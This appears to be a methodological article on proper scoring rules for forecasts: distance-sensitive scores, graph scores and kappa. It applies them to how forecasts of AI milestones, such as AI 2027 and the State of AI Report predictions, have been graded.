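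Overlapping windows work better. For each of the eight quarters, the grader takes the forecast's probability that the milestone will arrive in that quarter or an adjacent one, and computes its squared error. The totals are 2 for Near, 5 for Far, 3 for None and 0.75 for Spread. Each total is nine times the squared error of the three-quarter window fractions, so the totals rank the forecasts in the same order as the neighbourhood Brier divergence skill score. Near scores better than None, and no forecaster can expect to gain by misreporting their probabilities.

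However, other reports may score as well as the honest one. The score remains strictly proper only if the transformation keeps different outcomes distinct, and tolerance usually means treating some of them alike. The eight overlapping windows have this problem. If a forecaster moves 5 percentage points from each of quarters 2, 5 and 8 to quarters 1, 4 and 7 respectively, every window total stays the same, and so does the score. Adding even a small multiple of the ordinary quarter-by-quarter squared error fixes this but introduces a small double penalty.

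The ensemble version of the object method SAL also compares features of the forecast and observed maps. But because it averages over the forecast before applying penalties that don't suit an average, the true distribution doesn't get the best expected score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* suggests scoring the same features with proper rules instead.

### The case against the RPS

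Researchers disagree about whether scores for football forecasts should be sensitive to distance. In 2012 Constantinou and Fenton recommended the RPS for forecasts of match results because it accounts for a home win being closer to a draw than to an away win. The RPS became perhaps the most popular score for these forecasts, but Wheatcroft argues that forecasters should use the log score instead.

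In the most contentious of Constantinou and Fenton's examples, the home team won. One forecast gave 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win. The other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. The second forecast has the better log score, −0.51 against −0.56, because it gave the home win more probability. The first has a slightly better RPS, 0.195 against 0.200. Constantinou and Fenton also consider the first forecast better, partly because it would have been better for a gambler betting against an away win.

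Wheatcroft replies that nobody can tell from a single match which forecast was better. If a home team truly has a 90% chance, a forecast of 90% is better than one of 100%, even if the team wins. This is a correct objection to judging scores by single examples, but it doesn't favour either score. A more specific objection is that a home win is no evidence of whether a draw was more likely than an away win, so there is no basis for rewarding probability placed on the draw. For the gambler, Wheatcroft would add the probabilities of a home win and a draw and score the sum as a separate yes/no forecast.

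He also simulated results for 39,343 English matches, treating the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds as the true ones. He checked how often each score ranked a forecaster who knew the true probabilities above one whose probabilities were slightly wrong. The log score generally did so most often. When the wrong probabilities were very close to the true ones, squared error came second and the RPS last. When they were further off, there was generally no significant difference between squared error and the RPS.

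The paper misprints the formula for the RPS, squaring each category's error before adding the errors up instead of afterwards. The misprint probably didn't affect the results. The printed formula would give the second forecast in the example above a better score than the first, but Wheatcroft reports that the first scores better on the RPS, which matches the correct formula.

Another of the matches shows why the RPS needs more data. One forecast gives 60% to a home win, 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win, and the other swaps the draw and away-win probabilities. Both give a home win 60%, so a home win is no evidence for either forecast, and their log scores are equal. But the RPS favours the first forecast by 0.04 after a home win, the same as after a draw. These differences after home wins cancel out in the long run because the RPS is proper, but until then they add noise. In Wheatcroft's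 simulation of this pair, extra matches helped the RPS much less than they helped the other two scores.

Statistical theory predicts the log score's success in this contest. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results were under one forecaster's probabilities than under the other's. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test is better than one based on this ratio at telling which of two fully specified sets of probabilities produced the data. So if one forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, comparing log scores is the best way to find out whose.

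Real forecasters are never exactly right. Wheatcroft accepts that choosing the best of several imperfect forecasts is subjective, and leaves most of that question to future work. The log score can go wrong in these comparisons. If, of the two forecasters who gave 25% to the right quarter, the one with the rest on quarter 1 had given it 26% instead, that forecaster would have the better log score, −1.35 against −1.39, and would still be ahead after a hundred milestones with the same pattern. Yet anyone who planned around that forecaster's favourite dates would have been a year early, compared with a quarter early for the other. The RPS, where lower is better, is 2.19 for that forecaster and 0.56 for the other.

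Evidence from economics also partly supports the RPS. Machete describes a 2011 study of individual forecasters of British inflation, in which Boero, Smith and Wallis found that the RPS separated good forecasters from bad ones better than squared error did. They attributed this to the RPS's sensitivity to distance. Wheatcroft found that squared error did better than the RPS for small errors in football forecasts, so neither score is more efficient in general.

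The best reason to use a distance-sensitive score is that larger errors often cause larger losses. For a planner whose losses grow with every quarter of error, the S-score at the right quantile level equals the loss. The CRPS is twice the average of that loss over all quantile levels, so it suits a published forecast whose users have different and unknown losses. Wheatcroft's advice to score the forecast that the decision needs is still sound when the grader knows the decision. If a law takes effect at the end of quarter 6 and all that matters is whether the milestone comes first, the grader needs only the squared error for that one deadline. Near and Far would then rightly both get a perfect score.

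The case for using the RPS is weaker for football results than for dates. Football results have an order (home win, draw, away win), but someone who bets on the home team loses the whole stake on a draw, just as on an away win, so being one step off isn't necessarily better than being two steps off.

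## How should the right event in the wrong category be scored?

The distance between two dates is easy to measure, but somebody has to decide how far apart two categories are. Risk levels such as low, medium, high and critical have an order, so a forecast can be one level off. Risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity have no order, though some are more alike than others. A forecast can also name the wrong actor, for example by predicting that OpenAI will be the first to reach a milestone when Google gets there first.

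### Ordered risk levels

Suppose testers rate a new model's hacking ability as high, and three forecasters had each given "high" a 40% chance and put the other 60% on a single wrong level. Forecasters have answered real questions of this kind about OpenAI's models, but these numbers are invented to make the arithmetic clearer.

| Where the other 60% went | Squared error | RPS | RPS if the step from high to critical counts triple |
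|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Medium | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Critical | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.08 |

Squared error over separate categories gives all three forecasters the same score. The RPS, which compares cumulative probabilities, penalizes being two levels off twice as much as being one level off. It also treats "medium" and "critical" as equally close to "high", because every step counts as 1. That may be wrong. If a "critical" rating would stop a model's development and a "high" rating would only add safeguards, the step from "high" to "critical" is much bigger than the one below it. If the grader counts that step as 3, the forecaster who expected "critical" falls from joint first to last.

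The weighted version is just as safe to use. If w_k is the size of the step above level k, the score is

Σ w_k (F_k − O_k)².

Each term is still the squared error on a yes/no question, so the score stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive.

Researchers describe the ordinary RPS in conflicting ways. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) presents it as a score for categories that people can rank but whose differences they can't quantify. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) points out that its penalty grows linearly with each category, which implies equal steps. The second description fits the formula better, because the grader supplies only an order and the formula sets every step to 1. If the testers had split "medium" into two levels, the forecaster who expected "low" would have scored 1.08 instead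 of 0.72 for the same opinion.

Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, recommends the RPS for AI systems that grade medical images, but objects to two of its features. Its penalty grows linearly with distance from the correct level, while graders of disease usually want it to grow with the square of that distance. It also favours symmetric forecasts. If the middle of three levels is correct, a forecast of 30%, 40% and 30% scores 0.09 (after dividing by the number of steps between levels), while one of 45%, 50% and 5% gets a worse score of 0.1025, even though it gave the correct level more probability.

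Galdran's remedy is to add up the absolute gaps between the cumulative probabilities and square the total. That total is the transport distance, which rewards false certainty even when squared. A forecaster who believes the chances of three levels are 45%, 10% and 45% expects a penalty of 0.245 for reporting those chances, but only 0.225 for claiming to be certain of the middle level, which they think is 10% likely.

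The new score did well in Galdran's own tests on heart and eye images. Discarding the worst-scoring images improved the accuracy of the remaining labels faster with the new score than with the others. But Galdran measured accuracy by expected cost and weighted kappa, which both penalise distance, so the test favoured scores that do the same.

### When the forecast is a single label

Expected cost and weighted kappa are the usual measures when a forecaster names one level and gives no probabilities. To calculate expected cost, the grader assigns a cost to every combination of true and forecast level, then averages the costs over all forecasts. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, advises setting the costs with experts in the task and thinks machine-learning researchers use expected cost too rarely.

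Suppose a scoring rule deducts 1 point for each level a rating is too high and 3 points for each level it is too low, because underrating a dangerous model does more harm. A forecaster assigns probabilities of 10% to "low", 50% to "medium", 30% to "high" and 10% to "critical". The expected penalty is 4.2 points for answering "low", 1.6 for "medium", 1.0 for "high" and 1.6 for "critical", so the best answer is "high", although "medium" is more likely.

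If forecasters state probabilities, the grader can use them to find the label with the lowest expected penalty, then apply the penalty that label actually receives. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that this gives a proper score for any penalty table. An honest report leads to the label with the lowest expected penalty under the forecaster's own beliefs, so no other report can be expected to do better. The score isn't strictly proper, though, because someone 100% sure of "high" would get the same label, and so the same penalty, as the forecaster above.

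If the grader instead takes the *most probable* level as the label, the score is no longer proper even in the ordinary sense, unless all mistakes are penalized equally. The forecaster in the example would then score better by overstating the chance of "high" until it exceeded the chance of "medium".

Weighted kappa compares the labels with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

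The weights set how serious each mismatch is, and are usually the distance between the two levels or the square of that distance. This again raises the question of whether the steps between levels are equal. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) gives the example of essays marked from 1 to 5, where the difference between a 1 and a 2 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5.

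The bigger problem is that kappa's chance term depends on how often each label occurs in the whole set, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) sets out. Kappa therefore can't score a single forecast, and a forecaster can sometimes raise it by choosing labels they think are probably wrong. Suppose testers will rate each of 100 models either medium or high. Half the models have a 30% chance of "high" and the other half a 10% chance. A forecaster who calls every model medium can expect to be right about 80 of them, but gets a kappa of 0. Calling the 50 models with the 30% chance "high" lowers the expected number of correct labels to 60 but raises kappa to about 0.2.

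Kappa can also be misleading when one label dominates, as could happen if testers rated nearly every model "medium". *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11, worse than chance, for one set of ratings. Yet 78.6% of those ratings matched exactly and the rest were one point apart.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes that kappa was originally a way to compare two raters, neither of whom has the right answer. It still suits that job, for example when checking whether two teams of testers agree about the same models. For forecasts with a known outcome, expected cost is easier to interpret. Ferrer divides it by the cost of the best constant answer, so a result above 1 means the forecaster would have done better by giving every model the same rating.

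### Related domains

Risk domains have no order, so the RPS doesn't apply to them. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, offer a more general score, which they designed for problems such as tracing an epidemic to its source through a network of contacts. The grader draws a map with a point for each category and links between related ones. If the forecast gives category j a probability of p_j and the event happens in category i, the score is

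S = Σ p_j d(i, j) − ½ Σ p_j p_k d(j, k),

where d is the distance between two categories and the second sum runs over all pairs j and k. Lower is better. This is the CRPS formula with a distance on the map in place of a distance in time.

On a map without loops, d is the number of links between the two categories. If there are loops, each link is treated as an electrical resistor and d is the total resistance between the two categories, so extra routes bring them closer together. In a triangle, for example, any two corners are 2/3 apart instead of 1. Hilfiker and colleagues show that the score equals the RPS if the categories lie in a line, and amounts to ordinary squared error if every category is linked to every other.

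The resistance distance is what makes the score strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probabilities are q but reports p, the expected penalty exceeds that of an honest report by

−½ Σ (p_j − q_j)(p_k − q_k) d(j, k).

For resistance distances on a connected map, this is positive unless p and q are the same. If the map is in separate pieces, some dishonest reports go unpenalized. The reason is easiest to see on a map without loops, where removing any link divides the categories into two groups. The score is the sum, over all links, of the squared error in forecasting which group the event will fall into.

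Suppose forecasters are asked in which of four domains an AI model will first cross a danger threshold: biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or automated AI research. The grader links biology and chemistry to a point called "weapons", links the other two to a point called "software", and links those two points to each other. Domains in the same group are then two links apart, and domains in different groups three. A forecaster gives biology 50%, chemistry 20%, cybersecurity 20% and AI research 10%.

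The threshold is first crossed in cybersecurity. The average distance from the forecast to the outcome is

0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.3.

The second part of the formula counts each pair of different domains twice and then halves the total, so each pair needs adding only once:

- biology and chemistry: 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.20
- biology and cybersecurity: 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.30
- biology and AI research: 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15
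- chemistry and cybersecurity: 0.2 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.12
- chemistry and AI research: 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.06
- cybersecurity and AI research: 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.04

These add up to 0.87, so the score is 2.3 − 0.87 = 1.43. The same forecast would score as follows for each possible outcome.

| Domain where it happens | Probability given | Squared error | Graph score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
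| Chemistry | 20% | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| AI research | 10% | 1.14 | 1.63 |

Squared error is the same for chemistry and cybersecurity, but the graph score is lower for chemistry because the forecaster thought weapons more likely than software. On this map, the graph score is the squared error over the four domains plus the squared error on the weapons-or-software question. The forecaster gave weapons 70%, which adds 0.09 if that group is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. A grader who thinks the groups are further apart can lengthen the link between them, which scales up this extra term.

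As with dates, subtracting the second part removes the reward for false certainty. It lowers the expected penalty for an honest report from 1.74 to 0.87, while the expected penalty for claiming to be certain of biology stays at 1.3. Hilfiker and colleagues prove that the average distance alone is an improper score, and so is the distance from the forecaster's favourite category, which researchers often use.

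### The right event by the wrong actor

Some forecasts, including some of the State of AI Report's yearly predictions, get the event right but name the wrong company or country. The grader usually doesn't need to measure how close the named company or country is to the correct one, and can instead split the forecast into two questions, whether the event will happen and who will be responsible if it does. Under the log score, the scores for the two questions add up exactly to the score for the full forecast, because the probability of the full outcome is the product of the probabilities given for its two parts.

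Suppose Google is the first company to reach a milestone this year. Ana had given the milestone an 80% chance of happening this year and Google a 20% chance of being first if it did. Ben had given the milestone a 20% chance and Google an 80% chance of being first if it happened. Both therefore gave a 16% chance to what happened, so their log scores are equal at −1.83. Ana lost 0.22 on the event and 1.61 on the company, while Ben lost 1.61 on the event and 0.22 on the company. If the grader gives the company half as much weight as the event, Ana's penalty is 1.03 and Ben's is 1.72.

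Weighting the levels of a hierarchy in this way gives the hierarchical cross-entropy, which other researchers introduced for training image classifiers. Hilfiker and colleagues prove that it is strictly proper, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

The weight given to naming the right actor should depend on who is using the forecast. Someone who only wants to know when a capability will exist may not care which company builds it. A regulator with power over companies in one country may care a great deal, and might want the score to treat companies in the same country as close together. Someone worried about misuse might instead group companies by whether they let anyone download their models.

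### Who draws the map?

Every cost table or map depends on a judgement about which mistakes are nearly harmless, and reasonable people can disagree about that. In the four-domain example, a grader could have put biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in one group, as dangers from human misuse, and AI research in another, as a danger from AI systems escaping control. The forecaster gave the misuse group 90%, so the cybersecurity outcome would have scored 0.95, the same as chemistry, instead of 1.43. A grader who chose between these maps after the event could therefore make the forecast look good or bad. To prevent this, the grader should publish the map, including the lengths of its links, before forecasts come in.

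A dispute in Italy shows how the choice of weights can affect measured agreement. The national research evaluation agency, ANVUR, had 9,199 journal articles graded both by reviewers and by a formula based mostly on citations and journal rankings. Weighted kappa was 0.32 with equal steps between the four grades, and 0.38 with ANVUR's own weights, which were based on the 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 points that the grades earned. ANVUR preferred its own weights and called the agreement good. Baccini and De Nicolao (2015), in *Do they agree?*, reply that no earlier study had used such weights, and that either result would be fair at best under published guidelines. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) adds that, in the agency's table, a two-grade gap had a weight of 0.5 between the first and third grades but only 0.2 between the second and fourth.

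Some would reject any map of risk domains. If a company's safeguards are specific to a domain, a warning about the wrong domain is useless. A filter that blocks questions about growing viruses won't stop a model from hacking a bank, so a company that prepared for the first danger is as exposed to the second as one that prepared for nothing. Wheatcroft argues in general for counting only the probability given to what happened, and this argument is stronger for domains than for dates, because a safeguard that is ready a quarter early still works when the danger arrives, while one built for another domain may never work.

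Hilfiker and colleagues scored two image classifiers on a photograph of a tabby cat. One gave "tabby" 58.5% and cats of all kinds about 70%. The other ranked "tiger cat" first and gave "tabby" only 30.8%, but gave cats of all kinds about 83%. Squared error favours the first classifier, by 0.220 to 0.748, while the graph score favours the second, by 1.018 to 1.371. Anyone who needed the exact breed would want the first. Over 50,000 images, ranking ten classifiers by the graph score gave almost the same order as counting their wrong answers. Such differences are less likely to average out when there are only a few AI forecasts to grade.

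The objection holds for only some safeguards. Others, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or checking its users' identities, reduce the danger in several domains. A sensible grader would therefore base the distance between two domains on how much of the preparation for one carries over to the other. If no preparation carries over between any of them, all domains are equally far apart, and ordinary squared error or the log score is enough.

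Preparation may also carry over in only one direction. For example, biology safeguards might cover most chemical risks while chemistry safeguards cover few biological ones. The graph score can't represent this because its distances are the same both ways, and Hilfiker and colleagues leave one-way links to future work. A cost table can represent it, but the resulting score is not strictly proper. An event can also belong to two domains at once, such as a cyberattack that steals the design of a pathogen. The graph score allows only one correct answer, so the grader also needs either a rule for these cases or a separate yes/no question about each domain.

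## How have forecasts of AI milestones been graded?

Most published grades of AI forecasts follow simpler rules than the scores described so far, because forecasters usually give a single date, number or statement instead of a full set of probabilities. Graders have expressed delays as percentages, given half marks for partial success, looked up the probability forecasters gave the outcome, and compared predicted values with actual ones at the end of a year. The same near miss can look trivial under one rule and serious under another.

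### A delay as a percentage

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe in detail how AI might advance from April 2025 to superintelligence around the end of 2027. The group behind the scenario grades it with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a multiplier of 1 means that reality is on pace and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For an event with a date, the calculation is simple. If the scenario puts the event P months after its start and the event comes d months later than that,

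pace = P / (P + d).

In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, four months late. Counting whole months from April, this took six months instead of two, so the pace was one third of the forecast pace. But the scenario gives only the month, and the result depends on the day. If OpenAI reached $500 billion on 1 October, the pace is 0.33 for a forecast of 1 June and 0.49 for a forecast of 30 June. The project's own multiplier for valuation was 44%, which corresponds to a forecast of about 22 June.

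A delay lowers the multiplier most for forecasts with short lead times. A four-month delay gives a pace of 0.33 for a forecast made two months ahead and 0.83 for one made 20 months ahead. This is appropriate if everything is running slowly, since delays should then grow with time, but it exaggerates a one-off delay, such as a funding round that closes late. This may have happened with valuation, because a few months after the grade the project considered valuations about on trend.

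In the eight-quarter example, where the milestone arrives in quarter 5, Near has a pace of 0.78 and Far has 0.11, measuring from the start of quarter 1 to the middle of each quarter. None gives no date, so it has no multiplier. A forecast of quarter 6 would have a pace of 1.22, so the multiplier shows whether a forecast was early or late. An ordinary average of multipliers can mislead, however. If one event takes twice as long as predicted and another takes half as long, the multipliers are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests that events ran fast overall, while their geometric mean is 1.

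### One small slip, four grades

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the AI 2027 scenario's forecasts for August with actual results, six months after the scenario was published. The scenario forecast scores of 65% on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems. On 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and 82%. The post concluded that progress was about one month behind the scenario.

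| Grade | Basis | Equivalent pace |
|---|---|---|
| One month behind | Late September instead of August | depends on the starting date |
| 20–25% slower | About five months instead of four | 0.80–0.83 |
| 33% slower | 12 points in six months instead of 15 in five | 0.67 |
| 40–50% over | A guess that the missing points would come in October or November | 0.67–0.71 |

The last two grades sound different but describe nearly the same pace, because progress at two thirds of the predicted rate takes 50% longer. The post's author overlooked this in a reply, reasoning that if progress was 33% slower, events the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 28 months and come in August 2027. At two thirds of the predicted rate, they would take 31.5 months and come in November 2027.

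Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "August" means. The post's author read the forecast as "by the end of August", while the reader who put the delay at 40–50% counted August as four months away. Sonnet 4.5 came out 179 days after the scenario was published, which is 19% longer than the wait until 31 August and 49% longer than the wait until 1 August.

The test conditions matter even more. The 82% came from a set-up in which the model attempts each problem many times and a second program picks the best attempt. One reader doubted that such scores should count. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, the post gives 80% on SWE-bench Verified, while the AI Futures Project gives 74.5%. The scenario started from 72%, so Opus 4.1 had covered 8 or 2.5 of the 13 predicted percentage points, depending on which score is used. If progress is assumed to be linear, that is 0.62 or 0.19 of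 the predicted pace.

Another reader objected that such a small slip proved little, because even a firm sceptic of the scenario would probably not have expected a much larger error over the first few months. The objection is fair, since showing skill requires a comparison with other forecasts, and the post's author knew of none for these two scores from the same period.

### From 65% of the pace to five months ahead

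In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It grouped its 15 predictions into categories and combined the categories in several ways, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Combining the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, so weighting all the predictions equally would have given that topic almost half the total weight. The project preferred the lower figures because it is less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about what AI will be able to do with it.

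That choice moves the forecast by months. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 84% gives roughly May 2027 to July 2028. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved its own range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

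A multiplier also needs an agreed starting point, and the project lacked one for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. After publishing the scenario, the project lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to the scenario's original value for the start of the year, and uplift looked far behind pace. Suppose a scenario starts at 10 and rises by 1 a month, while the real quantity starts at 5 and also rises by 1 a month. After five months the real quantity has only reached the scenario's starting value, so its measured pace is zero even though both rose equally fast.

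The predicted path can be uncertain too. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human would need. This length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on a graph that the project had originally shared. The graph contained an error, so anyone who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that progress was slower than the model predicted.

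Some predictions can be wrong without being too fast or too slow. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project later judged the real lead to be no more than two months.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall figure to 70–90%. It also dropped old predictions from the list, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Dropping them is reasonable, because a forecast for mid-2025 that came true late keeps its low multiplier for ever and gives no information about the current pace. But SWE-bench had been one of the slow results, and removing it would raise the average even if nothing had sped up. A grader who changes the list should also publish the updated figure for the old list.

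By the latest grade, which uses a different measure, real progress is ahead of the scenario. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. In the 19 months from April 2025, real progress covered about 24 months of the scenario, or 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

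This grade is much less certain than the date of a valuation. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment. The grade also covers one quantity at one company, whereas the 65% figure is an average over many quantities. Still, the result was a large surprise to the forecasters. In August, even the most aggressive version of their newer model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more in November below 4%. On this measure, the scenario they had been grading as too fast was probably closer to what happened than the model was.

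None of these multipliers measures how accurate the scenario writers' own beliefs about dates were. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so they should have expected a pace a little below 1. A reply to *Checking in on AI-2027* gives a reason such scenarios tend to place events too early. If a writer gives every step its most likely date, some steps will come early and others late, but a step can be years late and can be early by at most the few months it was supposed to take.

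### Half marks

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the report grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. It gives two success rates, a strict one that counts only hits and another that also counts each partial as half a hit.

| Forecasts made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict | Half credit |
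|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

How poorly the 2025 forecasts did depends on how much credit partials get. The strict rate fell from 50% for the 2024 forecasts to 20% for the 2025 forecasts, while the rate with half credit for partials fell from 60% to 45%. The two rates differ by 25 percentage points for the 2025 forecasts, but by only nine over all 69 forecasts.

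The strict rule also has a version of the double penalty's main fault, because a forecast that nothing will happen can win. Someone who had bet against all 69 statements would have been right 36 times under the strict rule, or 52%, and would have beaten the forecasters. With half credit, the same person would have scored 43% against the forecasters' 57%. The report rejects a coin flip as a benchmark because most of its forecasts are about unlikely events, so a forecaster could do well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, and nobody would learn anything.

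By the published rules, a forecast earns a partial if it got the event right but not its size, if it credited a real trend to the wrong actor, or if reality came close to its threshold without crossing it. The right event at the wrong time is not on the list. The individual verdicts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) are less tidy than the rules:

- Two forecasts from 2023 had not come true after a year. The verdict on an investigation of a media company over the 2024 US election was "Not yet, but there's still time", and it earned a partial. The verdict on a training run costing over $1 billion was "Not quite yet", and it was a miss.
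- A forecast from 2021 required a small image model to match the record accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. The best candidate had about a fifth of the parameters and was 1.35 percentage points short. It counted as a hit.
- A forecast from 2024 expected Apple's research to speed up the trend towards AI that runs on personal devices. The trend continued without much help from Apple's research. Under the published rules this looks like a partial, but the authors marked it as a miss.

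One of the forecasts for 2025 graded "partial" was that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in November 2026, and it had to be graded before anyone had voted. A partial grade can therefore mean "nearly right" or "too early to tell", and half a point describes neither well.

State of AI Report's post-mortem says that the Apple forecast combined a forecast about what would happen with one about who would make it happen, and calls this failure "right trend, wrong protagonist". Splitting the question, as with Ana and Ben in the previous section, would have given the forecast credit for the trend and none for the company. It would also have removed the need to judge whether the whole forecast was half right.

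The authors found that more of their misses were errors of timing than of direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Their forecast of a $1 billion training run also missed its deadline and later came true.

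The paper nevertheless defends the one-year deadline, arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". A prediction without a deadline is indeed nearly worthless, but this is an argument for penalising lateness, and a score can do that without treating an event that comes three years late like one that never comes. The RPS, for instance, would add a penalty for each year of delay. Even if the verdicts stayed the same, recording when each missed event eventually happened would show readers how many of the 23 misses were late and how many were wrong.

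### The probability of the outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave to the outcomes that occurred. The questions included an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension with long texts).

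| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The four results are not independent evidence, though, because rapid improvement in language models drove all of them, so someone who underestimated that trend would have been wrong on every question.

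A low probability also doesn't show how late a forecast was. Suppose each group's beliefs about the date of the Olympiad gold formed a bell curve, and the percentages in the table were the chance of gold by 2025. The superforecasters' curve would then be centred two standard deviations after 2025, and the experts' about 1.4. If the standard deviation were two years, the superforecasters would have expected the gold in 2029, four years late. If it were five years, they would have expected it in 2035, ten years late. If the superforecasters had the narrower curve and the experts the wider one, the experts would have been almost seven years late, further off than the superforecasters despite giving gold by 2025 nearly four times the probability.

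Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change therefore worked well across the tournament as a whole, but it would have done badly on the AI questions.

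### From points to months

In the AI Digest survey, 421 participants forecast the values of several AI measures at the end of 2025. Many were early in their AI careers and expected very capable AI soon. Epoch AI judged their median forecasts of benchmark scores good overall, with one large underestimate, but found that they had greatly underestimated the revenue of AI companies.

An error in points on one test is hard to compare with an error in points on another, or with an error in dollars. Converting them all into time makes this easier. If a score rises in a straight line from S at the start of the year to R at the end, it passes the forecast value F after

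12 × (F − S) / (R − S) months.

Because revenue grows by multiplication, the same formula uses its logarithm. The last column of the table gives the results relative to the end of 2025, where "early" means that the predicted outcome happened before the forecasters expected it.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast value reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | half a month early |
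| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | under a month early |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months early |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months early |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9 months late, if ever |

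The starting revenue is Epoch's later estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Forecasters saw an older figure of $4.7 billion, which may have lowered their forecasts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% on a corrected version of OSWorld on 29 September, three months before the end of the year, which supports the estimate for that test.

Converting the errors into time changes which ones look large. The forecasts missed by 20 points on Cybench and 7 on SWE-bench, but the SWE-bench error is larger in time because scores there rose by only nine points in the year. The revenue forecast was wrong by almost a factor of two, which sounds worse than any of the benchmark errors, but revenue was growing almost fivefold a year, so the error was only about five months of growth.

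SWE-bench also shows how sensitive such conversions are to their assumptions. The survey first gave 55% as the current score, and its organisers updated this after OpenAI announced o3, which scored 71.7%. Starting from 55% makes the year's progress look faster, so the forecast of 88% is three months late instead of nine. Both figures assume that scores will keep rising beyond 81%, which they may not. Epoch found that the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, and other analyses estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty. A forecast above the highest achievable score can't be graded as a number of months late, because the predicted event will never happen.

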